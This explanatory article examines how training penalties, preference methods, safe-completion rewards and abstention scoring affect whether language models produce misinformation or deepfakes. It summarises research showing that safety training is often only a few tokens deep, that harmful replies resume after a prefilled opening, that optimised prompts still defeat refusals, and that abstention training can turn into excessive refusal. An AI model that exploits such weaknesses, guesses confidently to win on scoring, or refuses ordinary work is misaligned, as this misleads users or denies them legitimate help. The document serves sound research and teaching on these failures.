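# Can language models be trained to avoid generating misinformation and deepfakes?

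## What misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes are, and how a model comes to produce them

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who makes or shares it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that passes for a record of a real person or event. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made false text very easy to write, and related systems have done the same for false pictures, voices and video. Developers respond partly by giving unwanted output a low score during training, which makes the model less likely to produce such output again. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of falsehood.

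### Definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what "misinformation" means. One review of health research found 75 definitions of the word and related terms, according to the US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025). Much of the disagreement is about intention. In the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* framework, misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm, disinformation is false information that they knowingly share to cause harm, and "mal-information" is genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public. The National Academies committee left intention out of its definition because intention is a property of the person, not of the information, and is very hard to establish once many people have passed a claim on.

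The committee's choice suits language models better because a model can write the same paragraph for a propagandist and a novelist, and nobody can tell the motive from the paragraph. When AI-written text counts as disinformation, the intention is held by the person who asked for it or spread it.

Output is misleading if it is likely to leave its audience with a false belief, even if each statement in it is true. The committee is stricter and requires evidence that people were actually misled, because the same sentence can inform one reader and mislead another. During training, the judge (the person, rule or model that scores output) has to score a reply before the public has read it, so it can only estimate the reply's likely effect.

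The European Union's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places, events or things and that a viewer or listener would wrongly take to be genuine or true. The European Commission (2026) interpreted this definition broadly in its July 2026 guidelines. The subject doesn't have to exist, but it must be plausible, so the definition covers an invented but realistic person but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Content can be a deepfake even if its maker didn't intend to deceive, and whether it qualifies depends partly on what the audience expects.

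Four cases show where these definitions bite.

If a chatbot tells a parent that a vaccine needs two doses when the schedule calls for three, and nobody meant to deceive, the statement is misinformation rather than disinformation by almost any definition. What counts as misinformation can change, because the committee measures a scientific claim against the weight of accepted evidence at the time. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, but within months it had shifted to airborne spread. A model trained only on the earlier text would keep repeating a view that had since become misinformation. Some inaccurate statements are also useful simplifications. Doctors call anticoagulants "blood thinners", which is factually incorrect but helps patients, and a judge that marked down every such phrase would penalise good explanations.

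A clearly labelled satirical front page is not misinformation as the committee defines it, even if everything on it is false when read literally. The definition requires content to assert or imply a claim, and a reader who sees the label takes no claim about the world from the joke. If someone crops off the label and shares the picture, the same story becomes misinformation. Even on a labelled page, European law may treat a realistic AI-made photograph of a politician as a deepfake. The European Commission lists humorous images of real politicians among the deepfakes that need only a lighter form of disclosure, provided the satire is evident to the audience.

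A true statistic can be used to spread disinformation. In 2022 *The Washington Post* ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of COVID deaths", which was correct. Most of the people at greatest risk had had the vaccine, and some of them died anyway. Suppose 900 of 1,000 frail people have had a vaccine that cuts their risk of dying from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Then 18 vaccinated and 10 unvaccinated people die, so nearly two-thirds of the dead were vaccinated even though the vaccine cut the risk by four-fifths. Anti-vaccine groups recirculated the headline as a sign that vaccines do not work, and the newspaper later changed it. Someone who picks out such a figure in order to plant that belief is spreading disinformation, but a judge that checks each sentence separately would pass it because every sentence is true.

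In the last case, a presenter agrees to let a newspaper clone her voice for its podcast. The European Commission counts cloned audio of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news as a deepfake. It does not count cloned voices for fictional characters in an audiobook when nobody is deceived about who is narrating. Neither example depends on consent. The presenter's consent affects whether the clone wrongs her, but listeners can still be misled into believing that she recorded the podcast herself. If the script is accurate, the podcast is a deepfake that contains no false statements.

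### Three routes from a model to a false belief

A language model can lead people to false beliefs in three different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In the simplest case, someone asks a sincere question and the model gets the answer wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation, some of them after it had published articles on the same claims. The user and the developer both want a correct answer in such cases, so penalizing the model for errors does not create a conflict between them.

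A user who asks for a news report of an event that never took place wants something false, and a model that writes it has followed the instruction correctly. Training has to teach the model to decline only some of these requests, since novelists, teachers and satirists ask for much the same thing. Requested falsehoods are also not always easy to distinguish from a model's honest mistakes. After the murders in Southport, England, in 2024, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, concluded that AI had generated part of the false news that spread afterwards and that the site existed to make money, as Regent reported in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (2026). The operator of such a site may never ask a model for a lie, because they can simply ask for a steady supply of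 news and publish whatever it produces.

The remaining route is a user asking a model for synthetic media. In early December 2026, a video circulated of a woman who appeared to argue that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because the bells disturb Muslims. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) reports that it was AI-generated. A request for such a clip need not contain any false statement, since "A woman complains about church bells" could be a line from a comedy script. The clip deceives viewers because they take video to be a record of real events.

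### How developers build a chatbot

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next "token", which is roughly a word or part of one. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Many of the false statements a model makes without being asked to originate in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that the token that came next becomes more probable. This procedure does not check whether the text is true. The text includes textbooks, but also rumours, advertisements and fiction, and the model learns to continue all of them. Some facts appear so rarely that the model has little to learn from, yet it can still write a fluent, false sentence about them.

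Developers then fine-tune the model on sample requests with good replies, written by people or other models. Training the model to imitate these replies turns it from a system that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It will also readily write a fake news report when asked, unless the examples include refusals.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a judge scores them. Developers then adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the simplest case, a training penalty is a low score at this stage. The model learns to produce whatever scores well, so this training favours true replies only to the extent that the judge can recognise the truth.

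Post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, accounts for a growing share of recent progress, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment. Some companies publish the standard they train towards. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, including honesty. Anthropic uses the document in training, but Askell and Carlsmith warn that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

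### Pictures, voices and video

A chatbot can supply a picture in two ways. In some products, the language model writes a description and passes it to a separate image generator, often a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step until it has an image that fits the description. In other products, the language model generates the picture itself as a long series of image tokens, much as it generates text. Voices and video often come from separate generators too.

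If the image generator is separate from the chatbot, penalizing the chatbot during training does not change the generator's weights. Developers can train the chatbot to decline a request for a fake photograph of a minister, but anyone with direct access to the generator can bypass that training.

Most commercial services also use filters, which are programs separate from the model. One filter checks the request, for instance for the name of a public figure, and can block it before the model starts generating. Another checks the finished picture and can withhold it. These filters can stop a deepfake that the model would otherwise have produced.

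### What is in the model and what surrounds it

A model's trained behaviour is stored in its weights. Companies add other safeguards outside the weights, including filters, standing instructions that the user does not see, watermarks, and staff who close abusers' accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering "defence-in-depth". Developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the damage is smaller if one fails.

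A refusal looks much the same to the user whether it comes from training or from a filter, so people can easily credit training with something a filter did. A test that sends requests through a public app measures the whole system, including the filters. The difference shows up with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The downloaded model keeps its trained behaviour, at least until someone trains it away, but doesn't include the filters on the company's servers.

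European transparency law mostly covers how AI output is marked and labelled. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies that provide generative AI have had to put machine-readable marks on its output since August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Professional users have to label deepfakes, but people who make them in a purely personal capacity fall outside the Act. Neither the marking duty nor the labelling duty requires a model to refuse any request.

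### False, synthetic and harmful

The charity Full Fact reported in October 2026 that AI-made false content is now nearly a quarter of everything it checks (*What's the harm?*, 2026). It had informally counted four fact checks published in November 2024 in which it suspected AI, and at least 27 in October 2025 (*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, 2025). Fact checkers choose what to check, so these figures don't measure how much of the false content people see is made with AI.

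The October article drew on *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact with the University of Westminster. The researchers examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that had circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026, with tens of millions of views in total. They judged that 94 items created a substantively false or misleading understanding and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They also assessed whether each item could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud, abuse or damage to health, and found substantive potential in 46 items and very little or none in the other 66.

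At least 48 of the 94 substantively false items therefore had little or no potential for specific harm, since only 46 items in the whole sample were dangerous. Full Fact does not call those 48 harmless, because each gives the public another reason to distrust what it sees. The sample is a non-exhaustive snapshot, so the proportions may not hold for AI-made falsehoods in general. But a penalty that treated all 112 items alike would fall mostly on content that is unlikely to cause specific harm, such as a riot or financial loss.

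False content doesn't have to be synthetic. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that Full Fact, in its annual report for 2026, warned that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. Synthetic content can also exist for months before anyone attaches a particular lie to it. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) describes an AI-made video that had been circulating since 2025 before people began to share it as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. A judge that scored the video when it was new could not have checked the claim about Ukraine, because nobody had yet attached it to the video.

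## How a training penalty changes what a model says

Training a model against misinformation makes false replies less likely and other replies more likely. Suppose a user asks for a news report about a dam that burst last night, when no dam burst. A model not trained on such requests might write the false article 60 per cent of the time, refuse 10 per cent of the time, and offer something accurate, such as a report on how engineers inspect dams, the other 30 per cent. Developers want the model to write the false article less often, and their methods differ mainly in what they give the model to learn from.

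### Examples, comparisons and scores

The simplest method is fine-tuning on sample replies, including refusals of bad requests. Developers adjust the weights so that each token of the sample reply becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. This training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct token. If the model assigns the next token of a refusal a probability of 1 per cent, the loss for that token is about 4.6, compared with about 0.1 at 90 per cent.

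This procedure makes the false article less likely indirectly, by making the refusal more likely. Because probabilities add up to one, some of the refusal's gain comes from the article. The results also depend on what the examples cover, as *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) points out. A model trained on refusals of fake disaster reports may still write a fake court ruling.

Preference training uses bad replies as well as good ones. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a judge picks the better one. In the older version of the method, a separate network called a reward model learns from many such choices to score any reply. Developers usually assume that the chance of a judge preferring reply A to reply B equals exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)). If an accurate report scores two points more than a false article, judges should prefer it about 88 per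 cent of the time. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can train a model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Each step of their method, DPO, makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, with a stronger push on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute, but it only controls the gap between the two replies' probabilities. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that both probabilities often rise or fall together. Training meant to suppress the false article can therefore make it more probable, as long as the accurate report gains more.

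The simplest training penalty in reinforcement learning is a negative score that the judge gives to a bad reply. Some developers keep separate scores for usefulness and harm, and maximise usefulness while keeping average harm below a set limit. However, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) cites work showing that a limit on expected harm can miss rare but severe failures. For example, a model that often presents statistics in a slightly misleading way could have the same average harm score as one that very occasionally announces a false evacuation order.

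### How far a penalty pushes

Developers rarely let the score act alone. They also deduct something for every step the model takes away from its original behaviour, for two reasons that Rafailov and colleagues give. The reward model is only accurate on replies like those it learned from, and without the deduction the model can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. Training therefore maximises

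average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the strength of the pull back towards the original. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Putting the two terms under one logarithm shows that the whole expression is largest when

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

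where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the false article gets a penalty of −2 and the other two replies score zero. With β = 1, the article's 0.6 is multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.135, which gives 0.081. The three numbers now add up to 0.481, so the article's share is 0.081 ÷ 0.481, or about 17 per cent. With β = 0.5, the pull is half as strong and the exponent doubles to −4, so the article's share falls to about 2.7 per cent.

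| Reply | Before training | Penalty −2, β = 1 | Penalty −2, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False article | 60% | 17% | 2.7% |
| Refusal | 10% | 21% | 24% |
| Accurate alternative | 30% | 62% | 73% |

A finite penalty makes the false article rarer but never impossible. At a rate of 2.7 per cent, someone who sends the same request 26 times has about an even chance of getting the article at least once. Reducing the rate to one in a million with β = 1 would take a penalty of about −14, and a propagandist with an automated account could still make a million requests.

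The refusal and the accurate report keep their ratio of one to three, because the penalty applies only to the article. A model that already leaned towards refusing would mostly refuse. If developers want the accurate report, they have to reward it separately. Adding a score of +1 for it, with β = 1, lowers the probability of the article to 8 per cent and of the refusal to 10 per cent, and raises that of the accurate report to 82 per cent.

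Only the differences between scores affect the result. A reward of +2 for each of the other two replies and 0 for the article would produce the same table. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a request leaves the best policy unchanged. A "penalty" is therefore only a lower score relative to the other replies, and the training includes no separate punishment.

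Real training only approximates this optimum. "The false article" stands for an enormous number of texts, and the penalty applies only to those the judge labels false. Lowering β doesn't fix that, because a weaker pull gives the model more room to find replies that the judge scores too highly.

### Written rules and reasoning about them

Human judges are slow, and developers have to collect their opinions again when a policy changes. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harm with a short list of written principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own replies using a principle, and developers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of new replies against the principles, and its choices replaced human preferences in reinforcement learning. A principle for the dam request could be "prefer the reply less likely to leave a reader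 with a false belief". Developers can edit such a sentence quickly, but the judge model still has to work out whether it applies, and can't learn from the principle whether a dam burst.

A later method, deliberative alignment, teaches the rules to the model that writes the reply. OpenAI used it for its o1 and o3 models. The developers sort training requests into categories, each with its own written policy. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, receives a request and the relevant policy and reasons about how the policy applies. A judge filters out the bad answers. The developers then remove the policy from the remaining examples and fine-tune a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. This trains the model to recall the rules without seeing them. Reinforcement learning usually follows.

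Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested how well deliberative alignment carries over when a stronger model supplies the reasoning for a weaker one. Their training requests covered misinformation, harassment, violence and other categories. They combined seven teacher models with six students of up to 14 billion parameters. The students learned the style of reasoning but kept some unsafe behaviour, and bigger teachers did not reliably produce safer students. When the researchers drew eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had received an unsafe reply received safe ones more than half the time.

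The unsafe replies also resembled what the student would have written before training. Choosing the one of the eight replies that was least like the original model, as measured inside the network, cut successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on average across three tests. However, scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell by roughly 8 and 11 per cent. Something like this could be expected from the formula, because the old probability remains a factor in it however large the penalty is.

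### Scoring the reply instead of the request

A model trained on refusals mostly learns which requests to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this is. When a request for the technical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full. It refused a more sinister-sounding version that asked for the same information.

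OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025, training the model to choose between answering fully, answering in general terms, and declining with a reason and an alternative. In reinforcement learning, one judge scores the reply's safety (s) from 0 to 1, with lower scores for worse violations, and another scores its helpfulness (h) on the same scale. The reward is h × s. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for instance with a clear explanation and a useful substitute.

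Made-up scores for the dam request show the effect. The full false article might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, and gets 0.1. A reply explaining that the model can't report an event without evidence, and offering an article on dam inspection, might get 0.6. None of these rewards is negative, but the false article is still penalised in effect because the other replies score higher. The bare refusal also now scores lower than the more useful reply.

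OpenAI tested this on about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests. In the most controlled comparison, two models differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two models' replies to a separate sample of 2,000 requests. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's replies safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's, and found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and less helpful in 30 per cent. Its mistakes were also milder, with a third fewer replies in the worst category. However, Yuan and colleagues found a small rise in unsafe replies to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, which they attribute to low-severity cases.

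The requests concerned illegal activity, erotic content, hate speech and private data, but not misinformation. The results may not carry over to misinformation unchanged, for two reasons. Leaving the quantities out of instructions for an explosive makes them much less dangerous, so a model can still help in general terms, but making a false report of a burst dam vaguer doesn't make it true. The judge's task is also harder, because it can identify dangerous instructions from the reply alone but needs the facts to identify a false news report.

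OpenAI has since made safe completion its main measure of how models handle difficult conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of replies that stay within policy, with outside filters switched off so that the result reflects the model itself. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety tests and refused fewer harmless requests. Other developers and academics have also moved away from bare refusals, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replies that give reasons and offer safer alternatives.

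### Training on falsehoods with labels

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose "model immunization", a training method aimed specifically at misinformation. Developers normally try to keep false claims out of training data, but this method deliberately includes a small amount of them, each labeled as false and paired with a correction by fact checkers. The model learns to produce the correction. Raza and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training gives only a diluted signal about truth, because judges also reward style and helpfulness. They also argue that false claims share language patterns that a model can learn to reject, such as invented studies, vague phrases like "some experts believe", and questions that assume a cover-up.

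In one study, researchers collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science and mixed them with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs, so that the false claims made up 5 per cent of the examples. They then fine-tuned four open-weight models of between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40.1 to 52.5 per cent. The models also rejected 76 per cent of 200 false claims held back from training, up from 45.8 per cent before fine-tuning. Their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

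Mistral-7B, one of the models, rejected more false claims as the dose increased, from 64.5 per cent at a 2 per cent dose to 79 per cent at 5 per cent and 83.5 per cent at 10 per cent. Doubling the dose to 20 per cent added only 1.5 points, and by then the model's general knowledge score was 3.2 points below where it had started.

Raza and colleagues also trained a model on health claims alone. It rejected 84.2 per cent of false health claims, 68.5 per cent of false science claims and 61.8 per cent of false political claims. The researchers call this partial but meaningful transfer. The effect looks smaller given that the four models rejected between 41.5 and 51 per cent of false claims before any immunization. If false political claims are about as hard to reject as other false claims, health training raised their rejection rate by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

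The experiments leave large gaps. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. Stable results elsewhere make this unlikely, but Raza and colleagues warn that an immunized model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, and they leave measuring false refusals to future work. The zero-dose figures come from the original models, so some of the improvement could be due to the 30,609 truthful examples, although its steady rise with dose suggests that the false claims caused much of it.

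A more basic limit is that Raza and colleagues test whether a model rejects false claims, not whether it declines to write them. They acknowledge that a model may correctly answer that the Earth is round and still write a flat-Earth pamphlet on request. New falsehoods also appear faster than anyone can add them to a training set, so the transfer figures matter a great deal.

### A few words deep

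A refusal rate doesn't show how much training has changed a model's behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with the originals. They measured how much the two versions' predictions for each next token differed over a set of harmful replies. The predictions differed a lot for the first few tokens and only slightly after that, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

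The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can therefore make a false article very rare by suppressing its first words, without changing the probability of what follows them. Qi and colleagues found that the opening alone could prevent most harmful replies. Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the test requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Once a harmful reply had begun, the safety-trained Llama-2 continued it in 42 per cent of cases after five tokens and 57 per cent after forty.

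This is partly because ordinary training data doesn't include sample replies that start a fake news report and then break off in the third sentence to apologise. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful reply, so the judge has little there to penalise.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) also give a mathematical reason why nearly all the learning happens at the start of a refusal. After "I'm sorry, but I", even a model that hasn't been trained to refuse gives a high probability to the rest of the refusal, so the loss there is already low. They prove that the adjustments to the weights shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of the next token. The proof assumes near-certainty, but the probabilities they measured in two Llama models levelled off at around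 0.5, so it describes a tendency rather than a strict law.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by writing 256 training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal at some point in the first 100 tokens. They mixed these with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. After this training, Llama-2 continued harmful openings in only 3 to 5 per cent of cases, and its general quality fell slightly. The training helped less against prompts that a program had optimised to defeat refusals. The success rate of those prompts on the same set of requests fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent.

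Later proposals extend the idea. Lyu and colleagues train the model to recover wherever a harmful passage appears, because even a long refusal can go wrong halfway through. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference pairs in stages. It reports about three times as much suppression of unsafe text as standard DPO, and most of that advantage persists 20 to 100 tokens into the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation before it commits to answering, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment instead of the first words of a refusal.

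Teaching models to reason about requests may be the more important fix. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), researchers switched off the neurons a model relied on for reasoning. Its reasoning became much worse but its refusals hardly changed, which suggests that the refusals were based on surface features of the request. The researchers then fine-tuned models on refusals with step-by-step explanations.

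Some newer models still have this problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, October 2025) tested models including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The refusal rate of gpt-oss fell sharply soon after a harmful reply had begun. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing further into the reply, but then it also mostly stopped refusing. A Gemma model with the mid-reply repair still refused about half the time after a long harmful opening, while the unrepaired version almost never did. The repair moved the weak point further into the reply but did not remove it.

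Newer models are not necessarily safer either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 13 model families and found that three models from summer and autumn 2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, which was more than a year older. At the frontier, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to get around its training much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by an attacker model that wasn't used in that training. Those tests measure how often attacks succeed, not how far into a reply the training has changed the model.

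Training that changes only the opening words of a response can stop a model from writing a fake article, because a refusal starts at the first word. But it has no effect on mistakes in an honest answer, which usually come in the middle, at a name or date the model hasn't learned.

Further training can undo the effect of any of these penalties. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) notes that safety behaviour tends to degrade more easily than a model's other abilities. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them.

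## Falsehoods nobody asked for: penalising error and rewarding "I don't know"

When a model answers a sincere question with a plausible, confident falsehood, researchers call it a hallucination. Developers can reduce hallucinations by giving the model better information or by training it to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Penalising errors during training mostly teaches the model to abstain.

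### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that such errors begin in pretraining and persist because of how developers test models.

In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Half the statements to be sorted are true ones from the training text, and half are random, plausible errors. Any language model can sort them if we call a statement true whenever the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at one divided by the number of possible errors.

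If a tenth of all possible errors pass the cut-off, the model must produce those errors at least a tenth of the time. If a tenth of the true statements fall below the cut-off, a well-calibrated model also puts about a tenth of its output there. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are far more possible errors than true statements. Together, these make the model's rate of false output at least about twice its error rate at sorting true statements from errors.

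A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a standard statistical estimate of how much is missing from the sample. Country capitals appear over and over, so models rarely get them wrong. Mistakes in the training text cause more errors, but the result holds even if the text has none.

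Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The proof covers models that closely imitate their training text, and later training can make a model imitate that text less closely.

Language models often don't say "I don't know" when they should, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are usually scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores.

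Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, published in *Nature*. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

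### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to make errors cost something. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which the developer wants the model to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t.

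With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent likely to be right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90 per cent it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. Developers can get the same thresholds by giving 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for an error, so penalising error and rewarding abstention can create the same incentive.

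No single t suits every question, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust to the stakes.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with a stated penalty for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

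The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty level.

These experiments changed the instructions without changing the model's weights. Developers can also use the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, although the rule works well only if the model's confidence roughly matches its chance of being right.

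### Training with the rule

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule with t = 0.5. Its algorithm has the model write several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer gives the model a reason to prefer abstaining, which it lacks under a plain right-or-wrong reward, where both get −1.

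TruthRL trained two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When Llama-3.1-8B could draw on retrieved documents, the training cut its wrong answers from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent and raised its right answers from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. Training with the right-or-wrong reward produced more right answers, 60.3 per cent, but 39.5 per cent were wrong. TruthRL therefore gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, which is a better result if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

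The models lost more right answers when they had to rely on memory. Across four tests without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 per cent, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a and an answer has probability p of being correct, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. Their three settings therefore correspond to thresholds for p of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieval.

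| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues consider the neutral reward best because it gives the largest margin of right answers over wrong ones. That margin gives an error the same weight as a right answer. If errors should weigh three times as much, as they might in medicine, the bottom row scores higher, with 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6.

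Cruder methods can make a model far too cautious. The researchers compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, an older technique that fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. On a test of school mathematics, the R-Tuned Llama abstained on 91.3 per cent of problems and solved 2.4 per cent. The original Llama solved 83 per cent, and the TruthRL version 84.6 per cent.

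These questions all have short answers that a judge can compare with an answer key. A biography, by contrast, may contain fifty claims, and a model could avoid penalties by leaving out every date it was unsure of. TruthRL's tests do not measure how much useful detail users would lose that way.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) found that with fixed scores of +1, 0 and −1, this can start early in training and never reverse. On hard questions, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores higher than answering. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and shows that the pull back towards the original model can vanish too. TruthRL's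 models did not collapse, so the outcome depends on the details of training.

Later designs adjust the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search the web, gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the model can usually answer, and adds a penalty when training drifts towards collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining can cut wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

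### Chatbots and the news

Tests of public chatbots show what users get, though the results reflect web search and filters as well as training. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 18 per cent of answers in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they did not answer fell from 31 per cent to zero.

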